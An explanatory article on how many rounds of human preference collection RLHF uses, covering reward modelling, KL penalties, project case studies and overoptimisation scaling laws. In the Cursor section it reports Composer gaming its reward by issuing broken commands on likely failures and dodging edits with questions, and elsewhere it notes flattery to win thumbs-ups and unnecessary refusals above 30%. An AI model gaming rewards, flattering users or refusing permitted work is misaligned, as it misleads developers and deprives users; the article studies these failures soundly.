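# How many rounds of human preference collection does fine-tuning need?

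## What is a round of preference collection, and why would anyone want fewer?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) fine-tunes a language model on people's judgments of its responses. Nobody can write a formula that scores an answer for helpfulness or tone, but most people can tell which of two answers they prefer, and choosing takes less effort than writing a good answer. RLHF turns many thousands of these choices into a training signal. The method became widely known with the release of ChatGPT. It is now one component of post-training, the work of making a model useful after it has learned to predict text (Lambert, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, 2026).

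Developers who use RLHF can collect all their human preference judgments at once, on responses from a single version of the model. Or they can collect some, retrain the model, collect more on the retrained model's responses, and repeat. Each cycle is a round. Developers have a reason to want few rounds, since each one takes time and money beyond the price of the judgments themselves. But the model's responses change as it trains, so more rounds may be useful because judgments of its old responses may be a poor guide to its new ones.

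### From comparisons to a fine-tuned model

The procedure starts with a model that can already follow instructions, usually because developers have trained it on example answers (supervised fine-tuning). In reinforcement learning, this model is called a policy, a rule that gives each possible response to a prompt some probability. Developers sample two responses to the same prompt, and a person marks the better one, which produces a label. The format varies. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI showed people four responses at a time, so that labellers could compare more responses for each prompt they read. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic had people chat with the model and choose between two replies at each turn.

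People are too slow and expensive to score every response that training requires, so developers fit a second model to stand in for them. This reward model takes a prompt and a response and outputs one number. Most reward models rest on the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. If two responses have scores $r_1$ and $r_2$, the probability that a person prefers the first is

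$$P(y_1 \succ y_2) = \frac{e^{r_1}}{e^{r_1}+e^{r_2}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_1-r_2)}}$$

With scores of 2 and 1, the probability is 73%, so about 73 labellers in 100 should pick the first response. Only the difference between the scores matters, so scores of 12 and 11 give the same probability. A difference of 0 gives 50%, and a difference of 3 gives 95%.

Fitting the reward model means adjusting it to give the choices people made the highest possible probability. The loss for each label is the negative logarithm of the probability the reward model assigned to the actual choice. In the example, the loss is 0.31 if the labeller picks the first response and 1.31 if the labeller picks the second, so the less expected choice changes the model more. When the score difference is 3, the expected choice yields a loss of only 0.05. Even if a developer buys many labels, those that match the reward model's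 confident predictions change it very little.

The last step is to optimise the policy. It generates responses to a large set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm shifts probability towards the responses with high scores. Without a brake, the policy would drift towards text that the reward model happens to overrate, a failure known as overoptimisation. Developers therefore subtract a penalty and maximise

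$$\mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\left(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\right)$$

Here $r(x,y)$ is the reward model's score for response $y$ to prompt $x$, and the KL divergence measures how far the policy $\pi$ has moved from a reference policy $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, normally the model at the start of this step. The constant $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty for moving. For a single response, the penalty is $\beta$ times the logarithm of the ratio of its probability under $\pi$ to its probability under $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. At $\beta = 0.1$, which Ziegler and colleagues used for summarising news articles, a response that has become twenty times as probable loses 0.3 points of reward.

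*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) gives two purposes for the penalty. It discourages the policy from collapsing onto one kind of answer, and it keeps the policy's responses close to those the reward model was trained on. The second purpose makes the penalty a partial substitute for further rounds, because a reward model is trustworthy only on responses similar to those people have compared. The penalty keeps the policy close to such responses, while a new round extends the reward model's reliable range to the responses the policy now produces.

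*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced direct preference optimisation (DPO), which pursues the same penalised objective without a separate reward model. DPO raises the probability of each preferred response relative to the rejected one, with the reference policy as the baseline. In its standard form, it learns from a fixed set of comparisons collected before training begins, so it uses one round of collection unless developers choose to repeat the process.

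### What counts as a round

A round is one cycle of sampling responses from a fixed policy, having people compare them, and then updating the model. Stiennon and colleagues describe their procedure as repeatable steps in this order. *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* (2025) starts the cycle at a different point, with each round fitting the reward model to existing comparisons, updating the policy, and then collecting new labels. The two counts can differ by one because the second convention needs an initial dataset that only the first convention counts as round one.

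A larger source of confusion is that an RLHF project has at least three counts that could be mistaken for the number of rounds. One is the number of batches sent to the labellers. Lambert describes a typical contract with a labelling company in which the data arrives weekly over six weeks. If the same version of the model wrote every response in those six deliveries, the developer has received six batches but completed only one round.

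The number of rounds also differs from the number of times the reward model changes. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study with simulated labellers, includes a baseline that collects up to 200,000 labels in batches of 64. The reward model takes a training step on each batch, for up to 3,125 steps, but the baseline is a single round because all the responses come from the starting policy.

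A new round of preference collection begins when people compare responses from a changed policy. Counting rounds this way leaves out most changes to the policy, because during optimisation it updates repeatedly against the reward model's scores, with no person looking at the results. Ziegler and colleagues used 2 million sampled responses in this step and at most 60,000 human labels, or about 33 machine-scored responses for every label.

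Their summarisation runs show how far the counts can diverge within one project. The system sent labellers another batch whenever their queue ran low, aiming to keep at least 1,000 questions outstanding. It fitted the reward model 20 times, once before optimisation and 19 times during it. The policy changed after every 512 responses, or about 3,900 times, and labellers saw samples from whichever version was current. Calling this "20 rounds" would mean counting reward models. By the strict definition, only the opening stage was a clean round, because labellers compared responses from the unchanged starting model and the team fitted the first reward model to those labels before optimisation began. After that, labelling and policy updates overlapped, except when the system paused the updates to wait for labels.

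In practice, "a fixed policy" often means a fixed collection of policies. Stiennon and colleagues mixed summaries from the current policy with others from the initial policy, various baselines and human writers. Bai and colleagues often gave labellers several versions of their model at once, partly to keep the data varied. These mixtures still fit the definition as long as a new round includes responses from a newly updated policy.

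The number of labels is separate from the number of rounds. Suppose a developer can afford 100,000 labels. In a one-round plan, the starting model produces 100,000 pairs of responses, people compare them all, and the developer fits one reward model and optimises the policy once. In a ten-round plan, the starting model produces 10,000 pairs. The developer updates the policy on those comparisons, has the new policy produce the next 10,000 pairs, and repeats this until the tenth update. Both plans end with a reward model trained on 100,000 comparisons, but in the ten-round plan 90,000 of them are between responses from updated policies rather than from the starting model.

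These plans are points on one scale, which runs from offline collection through batched collection to online collection.

| Collection | Whose responses people compare | Rounds with 100,000 labels |
|---|---|---|
| Offline | The starting model's | 1 |
| Batched | Those of the latest model, after each large batch | For example, 10 batches of 10,000 |
| Online | Those of the latest model, after each small group | About 1,560 groups of 64 |

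*Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (2026) describes the two extremes. In the offline case, the responses to every prompt come from the starting policy $\pi_0$, so nothing the learner fits can influence the data. In the online case, the responses at step $t$ come from $\pi_t$, the policy based on the first $t-1$ observations. Asghari and colleagues describe an intermediate method, periodic RLHF, which changes the sampling policy every 400 batches, or 25,600 labels. A budget of 200,000 labels therefore allows about eight rounds. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, use a similar scale based on the number of training steps between refreshes of the model that generates responses. In their experiments, however, a reward model or an automatic checker supplies the judgments.

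Researchers do not use "offline" and "online" consistently. Stiennon and colleagues call their procedure "offline", although they alternated between collecting large batches of labels and retraining. Bai and colleagues call a roughly weekly cycle "online", but acknowledge that this departs from conventional usage because they trained a new model at each iteration instead of continuing to train the old one. Both groups collected labels in batches. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (Xiong, Dong and colleagues, 2023) adds a third setting, "hybrid". A reader comparing two studies therefore has to check when each one changed its sampling policy instead of relying on the label.

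### What a round costs and what it buys

More rounds also mean more waiting. In the smaller, six-week contract that Lambert describes, worth about half a million dollars, the first weeks go largely to calibration, and the buyer can expect to reject a larger share of the early batches for poor quality. The buyer hopes that the data will be visibly improving the model by the fourth or fifth week. Labelling companies also plan their workforces weeks or months ahead, so a developer cannot always pause collection while a new model trains. A ten-round plan has nine gaps between rounds, during which the labellers must wait, do other work, or keep judging a model that the developer is about to replace.

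Quality checks need time too. By the time Ziegler and colleagues identified a poor labeller, some of that person's answers might already have gone into the reward model. They also had to run labelling, reward-model training and policy optimisation together, so a bug in any part broke the whole system. They concluded that batched collection was the right middle ground. Stiennon and colleagues made that change, and their labellers agreed with the researchers on 77% of comparisons, about as often as the researchers agreed with one another. In the earlier project, labellers had agreed with the researchers on 46% of comparisons of Reddit summaries, while the researchers had agreed with one another on about 60%. The raw percentages are not comparable, because the earlier labellers chose among four options and the later ones between two, but the gap between labellers and researchers did close. Longer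 batches cannot explain all of the improvement, because the later team also trained its labellers closely and gave them regular feedback.

The amount of retraining also grows with the number of rounds. Teams commonly fit each new reward model from scratch to all the labels collected so far. If ten rounds each collect 10,000 labels, the first fit processes 10,000, the second 20,000, and so on up to 100,000, for a total of 550,000. Collecting the same labels in a single round would mean processing only 100,000. The developer must also optimise the policy ten times. Asghari and colleagues say that more frequent updates give better results, but that the repeated training becomes computationally burdensome. They instead adjust the existing models a little after each batch. This avoids the retraining but requires labels to come back without delay, which a simulator can manage and a contracted workforce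 cannot.

Each round also requires evaluation, because a team should check that a new policy is better before collecting the next batch of labels on it. In their final comparisons, Ziegler and colleagues used 1,024 prompts with three labellers each, which comes to 3,072 judgments for one pair of models. A check of that size after each of ten rounds would take nearly a third as many judgments as the 100,000 labels allotted to training. Some of these judgments can be reused. The same team added the comparisons it used to monitor progress during training to the reward model's training data.

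The benefit of a new round is that people label the current model's responses. Suppose the starting model often rambles. Most first-round labels will then show that people prefer concise responses to rambling ones, and the updated policy will ramble less. Another 10,000 comparisons from the starting model would mostly repeat that lesson, while comparisons between the updated policy's concise responses would help identify its remaining faults. Bai and colleagues began sending their newest models to labellers for this reason. They expected the best available policy to produce responses near the top of the quality range, where the reward model had seen too few examples to judge well.

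Multiple rounds are common in production systems, where the pipeline is "rarely a single pass", according to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026). This doesn't show how much each round contributes, because a project that adds rounds usually also adds labels and improves its training settings. In Bai and colleagues' first comparison, the weekly-updated model had about 20% more data and better settings than its one-off predecessor, so the team ran a second experiment with equal-sized datasets to separate the effects.

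The question is therefore how the quality of the final policy changes with the number of rounds $K$ when the total number of labels $N$ is fixed. A common measure of quality is the win rate, the share of comparisons in which people prefer one model's response to another's. If a model trained on 100,000 labels over ten rounds beats one trained on 100,000 labels in a single round, the margin is the benefit of the nine extra rounds, which a developer can weigh against nine more cycles of waiting, checking, retraining and evaluation. If most of the margin comes from the second and third rounds, a developer could skip the rest with little loss.

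## How many rounds have real projects used?

Projects that publish a figure report between four and fifteen rounds or versions, and two recent coding products retrain on users' reactions several times a day. The figures are hard to compare because not all projects count the same thing.

| Project | Published figure | What the figure counts |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Reddit summaries, 2020 | 4 | Generations of the reward model |
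| InstructGPT, 2022 | "Most" labels on supervised models | Share of labels, not rounds |
| Llama 2, 2023 | 14 and 5 | Weekly label deliveries; versions of the policy |
| Llama 3, 2024 | 6 | Rounds of collection and retraining |
| Nemotron-4, 2024 | 4 | Stages of policy training, largely on synthetic data |
| CharacterFlywheel, 2024–25 | 15 | Versions of the policy |
| Cursor Tab, 2025 | One every 1.5–2 hours | Policy updates from user reactions |
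| Cursor Composer, 2026 | Up to one every 5 hours | Policy updates from user reactions |

### Early projects mostly labelled early models

Stiennon and colleagues did not follow their repeating cycle exactly. They changed their data collection and training as labels accumulated, and they had no systematic plan for choosing which models' summaries to send to labellers. The clearest count is of reward models, which they trained in four generations, each on all the labels collected so far. Their published counts add up to about 10,800 labels for the first generation, 41,900 for the second, 47,100 for the third and 64,700 for the fourth. The rounds were very unequal, with about 31,000 new labels before the second reward model and only about 5,000 before the third. Later generations also had better training settings and cleaner data.

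By the same counts, both summaries came from human writers or from models trained only on human examples in about 63% of comparisons. In the other 37%, a reward model had influenced at least one summary, either because a policy trained by reinforcement learning wrote it or because the team sampled many summaries and kept the one with the highest score. Policies trained by reinforcement learning appeared in only about 23% of comparisons.

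Spreading collection over a long project also meant that labellers' standards might change between batches. To detect this, the team had labellers compare a supervised model's summaries with the human-written ones in most batches. The labellers' preference between the two stayed roughly constant.

InstructGPT, OpenAI's forerunner to ChatGPT, relied even more on early models. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) report that most of their comparisons came from supervised policies and only "some" from policies already optimised against a reward model. Their labellers ranked responses to about 33,000 training prompts. The largest InstructGPT model then beat GPT-3, an untuned model of the same size, in 85% of human comparisons. Evidently, a project can improve a model greatly even if most of its labels are for early models'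 responses. However, the 85% also includes the benefit of supervised fine-tuning, and the team had no version trained with more rounds to compare against.

### Llama 2 and the rise of near-ties

Meta's Llama 2 has the most detailed public record of label deliveries. *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin et al., 2023) lists 14 weekly batches totalling 1,418,091 comparisons. The batches grew from 5,561 comparisons to 249,356 as Meta took on more labellers and they became faster. Over the same period, Meta trained five successive policies, RLHF-V1 to RLHF-V5, roughly one for every three deliveries. The number of rounds is closer to five than to fourteen, because Meta's practice was to collect comparisons on its latest models before each new round of tuning.

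It is hard to tell how much each round contributed. The last seven batches held 80% of the labels, so later versions had far more data, and fresher data. The training method changed too. Up to V4, Meta used only rejection sampling, in which the policy generates several responses to each prompt, the reward model picks the best, and the policy is trained on those. After that, Meta added a stage of conventional reinforcement learning.

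Llama 2 overtook ChatGPT on both helpfulness and safety at V3, as scored by Meta's own reward models. Human evaluators found the largest finished model only roughly level with ChatGPT on helpfulness, preferring it on 36% of prompts and calling 31.5% a tie.

Meta trained V3 only on responses sampled from V2, and the new model became worse at some tasks, such as writing rhyming poems. For later versions, Meta added the best responses from all earlier ones, which Meta says fixed the problem. More rounds give a model more chances to lose abilities, so developers who retrain repeatedly may need to keep older responses in the training data.

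Labellers also rated how strongly they preferred their chosen response, on a four-point scale from "significantly better" to "negligibly better" or unsure. In later batches, the share of near-ties rose sharply and the share of strong preferences fell. Touvron and colleagues attribute this to the models improving, since people find it hard to choose between two good answers.

Near-ties are harder to learn from. On Meta's helpfulness test set, the helpfulness reward model agreed with labellers on 80.7% of pairs with a strong preference but only 54.7% of near-ties, where guessing would give 50%. Human labellers also agreed with each other less often when responses were similar.

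Suppose 80% of people would prefer the first response in one pair and 55% would in another. A single label has a 20% chance of favoring the less popular response in the first pair and a 45% chance in the second. The number of votes needed to tell which response is more popular grows with the inverse square of the distance from 50%. That distance is 30 points for the first pair and 5 for the second, so the second pair needs about 36 times as many votes.

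A near-tie between two responses still changes the reward model. If the model gives each response a 50% chance of being preferred, the loss is 0.69 whichever one the labeller picks, so the model adjusts, but the next label might well reverse the adjustment. Later labels are therefore noisier than early ones, and the differences in quality they could reveal are smaller.

Later labels were still useful. The accuracy of Meta's reward models rose with each week's data and had not levelled off by the end. At Meta's request, labellers also wrote harder prompts over time, so later batches covered skills that the first ones had missed. Each new label was probably worth less than earlier ones while the total value kept growing, and Meta was buying many more labels.

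### Six rounds for Llama 3 and four for Nemotron-4

In 2024, Lambert compared several companies' recipes in his newsletter, Interconnects. He counted five rounds for Llama 2, six for Llama 3.1 and four for Nvidia's Nemotron-4.

In each of Llama 3's six rounds, Meta collected new preference labels and new examples for supervised fine-tuning, using several of its latest models to write the responses being compared. It trained the reward model on all the preference data collected so far, but it trained the policy with DPO mainly on the latest batches, so that the pairs resembled what the current policy would write.

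Meta also changed how it handled near-ties, discarding pairs in which the labeller saw only a slight difference and keeping those in which one response was "better" or "significantly better". If near-ties keep becoming more common, this rule will discard a larger share of each new batch, raising the price per usable label even if the price per label stays the same. Labellers could also edit the winning response to improve it. An edited response ranks above both originals, so one task can yield more than one clear preference.

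According to Interconnects, Nvidia trained Nemotron-4 with two rounds of supervised fine-tuning followed by four of preference optimisation, using a large amount of synthetic data in place of human labels. The four preference rounds were updates to the policy, and Nvidia did not necessarily collect new human comparisons for each one.

### CharacterFlywheel's fifteen versions

*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes the longest documented series, 15 versions of the model behind a Meta product that lets people create and talk to AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The versions date from January 2024 to April 2025 according to the results section, but the introduction gives September 2025 as the end. A new version appeared about once a month, with seven before the public launch in July 2024 and eight after it.

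The figure of 15 counts versions of the policy, each of which went through a full cycle. Meta deployed a model and gathered conversations from internal testers and, after launch, from the public. Trained annotators compared alternative responses to these conversations, or chatted with a character and judged its replies turn by turn. Meta then retrained the reward models on the enlarged dataset, trained a new chat model from Llama 3.1, and chose the best candidate for release. The alternative responses came from a pool of models or from rewriting prompts, so annotators did not judge only the newest model.

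Before launch, human evaluators preferred each new version to the previous one in only 50.2% to 52.5% of comparisons. Against GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, the win rate rose from 37.4% for V3 to 46.2% for V7. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, four successive steps would produce that rise if each version beat the last about 52.3% of the time. Together the four steps closed most of the gap with GPT-4o, though a single step of that size is barely distinguishable from no progress.

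After launch, Meta tested every version on live users for seven days. It typically assigned 10% of traffic to the new model and another 10% to the current one, then compared engagement breadth (how regularly people used the product during the week) and engagement depth (how much they used it, among those who used it at all). Seven of the eight versions improved both. V11 raised breadth by 4.47% and depth by 18.2%, while V14 raised them by 8.8% and 11.2%.

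V12 was the exception, with breadth almost flat (+0.05%) and depth down 2.9%. Yet on conversations from public users, the reward model had rated V12's responses above the previous version's 70.7% of the time, compared with the usual 50% to 65% for successful versions. On internal conversations, the figure was only 43.7%. Nie and colleagues concluded that they had optimised too hard against a reward model overfitted to user traffic, and had pushed the policy towards responses the reward model could not score reliably. Emoji use had also jumped in V11 and V12.

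The team then set a rule that a new version's win rate, as judged by the reward model, should stay below 65% and ideally near 60%. It also changed the annotation guidelines and the data to reduce emojis. Engagement gains returned in V13 to V15.

Other measures also worsened and then improved. Unnecessary refusals on internal conversations peaked above 30% in V5 and V6 and had fallen to about 20% by V15. The share of responses that broke a character's instructions fell from 26.6% in V2 to 17.9% in V4, rose to 22.2% in V5, and then dropped to 5.8% by V8. Extra rounds gave the team several chances to notice and correct such faults.

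Monthly collection also kept the reward model useful. In late 2024, the team trained four successive reward models, each on all labels collected up to a given date, and tested each on every batch. The table shows their accuracy on existing conversations that annotators had judged.

| Reward model trained on labels up to | September batch | October batch | November batch | December batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
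| September | 72.5% | 57.2% | 55.8% | 57.5% |
| October | 71.5% | 72.1% | 55.7% | 55.5% |
| November | 73.2% | 74.3% | 72.5% | 61.9% |
| December | 74.2% | 73.5% | 75.4% | 74.2% |

The September model lost about 15 points on the next batch and then stayed near that lower level, so most of the drop came within a month. On live chats with annotators, the same model scored 60.8% on its own batch and between 50.0% and 51.3% on the next three, which is about chance. Changes in the policy may not explain the whole drop, because the product and its users were also changing.

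Meta also tested the effect of fresh prompts. Starting from the same checkpoint, it trained two models by reinforcement learning, one with prompts from conversations with the latest model and the other with prompts from conversations with earlier versions. The model trained on the newer prompts had 10.6% more engagement depth and 1.6% more engagement breadth. This is evidence for keeping data current, but the test varied the prompts, not the age of the preference labels.

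Meta changed more than the preference labels across the 15 versions, so the results do not isolate the effect of 15 rounds of labeling. Adding image generation in V9 raised breadth by 1.7% in its own test, and Meta extended the feature in V10. A change of training algorithm added another 1.52%. Engagement is also an imperfect measure of quality, since people may spend more time with a model for reasons other than better answers.

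### Products that retrain within hours

Cursor, which makes a code editor, has shortened the cycle from a month to hours by learning from whether programmers accept or ignore its model's suggestions for their next edit. The model, called Tab, handles more than 400 million requests a day. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, 2025) reported that releasing a new version and collecting the data for the next step took 1.5 to 2 hours. At that speed, back-to-back cycles would produce 12 to 16 versions a day.

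In a simplified version of their reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If users accept a suggestion with probability $p$, the expected reward for showing it is

$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25$$

The model therefore gains from showing a suggestion only when its chance of acceptance exceeds 25%. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate.

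Cursor releases new policies quickly because its training method estimates how to improve the current policy from that policy's own actions. After an update, the existing data comes from the previous policy, so Cursor has to release the new one to get valid samples.

By March 2026 Cursor was applying a similar method to Composer, a model that carries out longer programming tasks. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes releasing a new version as often as every five hours, after checking it for regressions. In live tests, Composer's edits were 2.28% more likely to remain in the user's code, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. Each round still used billions of tokens of user interaction, because noisy feedback made large batches necessary.

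These products get their feedback from ordinary use. No labeller compares two responses, so they do not collect preferences in the strict sense. The feedback usually arrives within an hour, and Cursor does not have to pay for labels or wait for a contractor. But the model can exploit gaps in the reward. Composer learned to issue broken commands on tasks it was likely to fail, because Cursor was discarding those examples instead of penalising them. It also learned to ask clarifying questions to avoid risky edits. Cursor corrected the reward in both cases.

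At Meta, Nie and colleagues found user reactions less reliable. People often gave a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when the model tended to flatter them, so a policy optimised for thumbs-ups would learn flattery. They used such signals only to help select training examples, not as a direct reward. A programmer's decision to keep an edit is probably better evidence of usefulness than a thumbs-up, which may only be a polite goodbye. Hourly retraining is therefore realistic mainly where ordinary use produces a trustworthy signal.

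*Position* (2026), a paper arguing that deployed reinforcement learning systems should keep learning, cites Tab as a model for others. It contrasts Tab with the usual practice of leaving a system unchanged until it is stale and then retraining it. But it advises developers to check whether their setting warrants the investment before building the infrastructure.

### Learning needs and delivery schedules

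A published round count can reflect what the model needed or when the labels arrived. In Interconnects, Lambert calls multiple preference rounds "likely mostly a practicality", because labelling companies deliver data in instalments and a series of small training runs is less risky than one large run at the end. On this view, a laboratory that received all its labels at once might have chosen fewer rounds.

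Touvron and colleagues at Meta collected labels on their latest models to keep the reward model accurate, and CharacterFlywheel's reward models did lose accuracy from one batch to the next. Lambert reports a related failure at Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. On a small paid contract, his former team there tried to train one model on preference data collected for another, and it did not work.

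Both explanations can hold within one project. Llama 2's 14 deliveries followed a weekly collection schedule, while its five policies reflected decisions about when to retrain. Cursor's cycle follows from its training method, and the length of the cycle depends on how fast the company can release a model and gather reactions.

Lambert estimated in Interconnects that Meta spent $10–20 million or more on preference data for Llama 3.1, based on the Llama 2 figures and rumours. That is 20 to 40 times the half-million-dollar contract he describes elsewhere. The estimate covers labels for the final model and may leave out experiments and evaluation.

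Developers have left many other details unpublished. Meta reported the mix of topics in Llama 3's preference data as percentages, with general English making up 82%, but did not give counts. *CharacterFlywheel* reports the accuracy of its reward models but not the number of labels used in each round. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic do not appear to have released comparable round counts for their recent flagship models. Lambert wrote in 2024 that nobody outside the laboratories knew whether there was a limit to the gains from further rounds.

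## Why do labels from a single round go stale?

Labels go stale because they compare responses that the current policy no longer produces. Meta's September reward model for CharacterFlywheel lost about 15 points of accuracy on October's conversations, although the people who labeled September's responses would probably have made the same choices a month later.

### How training moves the policy away from its labels

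In a one-round project, the reward model learns only from the starting policy's responses. As optimisation changes the policy, its new responses look less and less like the ones people compared, so the reward model is extrapolating when it scores them. Statisticians call this mismatch between training data and later data distribution shift.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives answer length as an example. If longer answers are always better in the training data, the reward model will learn to score longer answers higher, even at lengths where extra words no longer help.

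More labels of the same kind would not fix this, as an invented example shows. Suppose the true quality of an answer $x$ hundred words long is $x - x^2/4$, which peaks at 200 words. The starting policy writes answers of 50 to 150 words, and the reward model can only fit a straight line. Over that range quality rises by about 0.5 points per hundred words, so the reward model learns that slope. It then predicts that a 400-word answer is 1.5 points better than a 100-word one, when it is actually 0.75 points worse. Another 100,000 labels on short answers would only estimate the same slope more precisely. With labels on answers of 250 to 350 words, the reward model would learn a slope of about −0.5, which would move the policy back towards shorter answers.

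Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) argue in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that when a reward model cannot represent human preferences exactly, the best fit depends on which responses it has to score. Even a reward model trained on unlimited labels for the starting policy's responses will therefore generally not be the best one for a later policy.

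One method meant to address stale labels without collecting new ones retrains the reward model on the old comparisons, giving more weight to pairs that the current policy would be likely to produce. In a simulation on Reddit summaries, with a large reward model as the judge, a one-billion-parameter policy's win rate against reference summaries rose from 62.9% to 73.6% after two such retrainings.

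Reweighting may explain only a small part of that gain. Each retraining also moved the KL penalty's reference point to the latest policy. In a separate single run, that change alone raised the win rate from 59.6% to 67.5%, compared with 71.7% for the full method. The team also flattened the weights so heavily to keep them stable that, by their formula, a pair that had become a million times less likely would keep about 99% of its weight. Old labels can evidently support more training than a standard run gets from them, but the experiment is weak evidence that reweighting can replace a new round.

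Prompts can shift as well as responses. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), a paper on a set of reasoning models, reports that prompts unlike those in the reward model's training data often made training unstable or made it collapse. The researchers limited this stage to prompts from the preference dataset and left out mathematics. They also found that larger reward models, such as one with 72 billion parameters, handled unfamiliar responses better.

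### Measuring overoptimisation

Measuring true quality throughout training would take a huge number of human judgments, so Gao and colleagues replaced the human labellers with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the higher-scoring response as preferred, and trained smaller proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90% of these labels. They then optimised policies against a proxy and scored the results with the gold model. The proxy's score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell.

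To describe the curve, they measured how far the policy had moved by $d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. For reinforcement learning, the gold score followed

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

where the logarithm is natural and the starting policy scores 0. The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ come from fitting the curve, and this $\beta$ is unrelated to the penalty constant in the RLHF objective. Roughly, $\alpha$ sets how much the policy gains per unit of distance, and $\beta$ sets how quickly the gain erodes as the policy moves further away.

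The curve peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$, where the score is $\beta d$. With illustrative values of $\alpha = 0.6$ and $\beta = 0.2$, the gold score peaks at 1.48 when $d$ is about 7.4, a KL divergence of 55. By $d = 20$ the policy is no better than when it started. Whatever the constants, the curve returns to zero at 2.7 times the peak distance.

Larger proxy reward models had a smaller $\beta$, while $\alpha$ hardly changed. Gao and colleagues attribute the $\beta$ term mostly to failures on unfamiliar responses, so a larger reward model seems to extrapolate better. More labels also helped once there were more than about 2,000. Four passes over the same labels gave no improvement over one pass, while one pass over four times as many labels did much better.

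The KL penalty did not raise the gold score a policy could reach at a given distance. It had an effect similar to early stopping, although the team warned that this result might depend on their training settings.

DPO has no separate reward model, but its labels go stale in the same way. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues trained policies with DPO and two related methods and had GPT-4 judge the results. Win rates rose and then fell as the policies moved further from the starting model. When the penalty for moving away was weak, most runs performed best after only a quarter of the data.

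The pattern also appears with newer kinds of reward. In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), the reward came from scoring responses against a list of criteria. In one medical run, the gold score peaked at 31.2% around step 240. By step 600 it had fallen, while the proxy score had climbed to 72%.

Not every reward fails so quickly. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) describes training a policy on questions with checkable answers, where the reward was a judge model's estimate of how likely each answer was to be correct. The reward stayed 4 to 6 percentage points below the policy's true accuracy for all 100 training steps, with no sign that the policy was exploiting it. One hundred steps may have been too few to show the problem, since the medical run was still improving at the end. But correctness is also a narrower target than general quality, and a judge that recognises correct answers may not need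 fresh labels when the policy's style changes.

### What extra rounds do to the curve

Gao and colleagues extended their formula to several rounds. Suppose a developer wants to move the policy a total distance $d$ in $k$ equal steps, collecting new labels and fitting a new reward model before each step. Each step covers a distance of $d/k$ and starts a fresh curve, so it adds

$$\frac{d}{k}\left(\alpha - \beta \log \frac{d}{k}\right)$$

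Adding up $k$ of these steps cancels the $k$ in front, and $\log(d/k)$ equals $\log d - \log k$, so the total is

$$R = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d + \beta \log k)$$

The gain over a single round is therefore $\beta d \log k$, so each doubling of the number of rounds adds about $0.69\,\beta d$. Two rounds give a third of the gain of eight, and four rounds give two thirds.

In the illustrative example, a policy at $d = 7.4$ scores 1.48 after one round, 2.50 after two, 3.53 after four and 4.55 after eight. The gain is also proportional to $d$, so a developer who wants only a small change to the model gains less from extra rounds.

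These fractions depend on the logarithm in the fitted curve. Gao and colleagues chose that form for reinforcement learning because the alternatives they tried fitted worse. But in the DPO experiments, Rafailov and colleagues found that a quadratic in $d$ fitted about as well. If the curve is $d(\alpha - \beta d)$, the same derivation gives a gain of $\beta d^2(1 - 1/k)$, which levels off as $k$ grows.

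| Rounds | Gain with the logarithmic curve | Share of the eight-round gain | Gain with the quadratic curve | Share of the eight-round gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $0.69\,\beta d$ | 33% | $0.50\,\beta d^2$ | 57% |
| 4 | $1.39\,\beta d$ | 67% | $0.75\,\beta d^2$ | 86% |
| 8 | $2.08\,\beta d$ | 100% | $0.88\,\beta d^2$ | 100% |
| 16 | $2.77\,\beta d$ | 133% | $0.94\,\beta d^2$ | 107% |

On both curves, the gain per round is largest at the start, but the curves differ in how much gain remains after four rounds. A good fit to one-round data cannot settle this difference, because it depends on the curve's shape at short distances, where the logarithmic form is least reliable. The slope of that form becomes infinite as $d$ approaches zero, and Gao and colleagues say the form probably fails there. They therefore expect the $\log k$ gain to hold only up to some maximum number of rounds, which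 they did not measure.

The derivation also assumes that $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay the same in every round, which is optimistic for a developer with a fixed number of labels. If 100,000 labels are split evenly over ten rounds, the first reward model is trained on only 10,000, and a reward model trained on fewer labels overoptimises sooner. Giving every round an equally good reward model, as the formula assumes, could take nearly $k$ times as many labels. Later rounds might do better than the formula predicts if each reward model is trained on all the labels collected so far.

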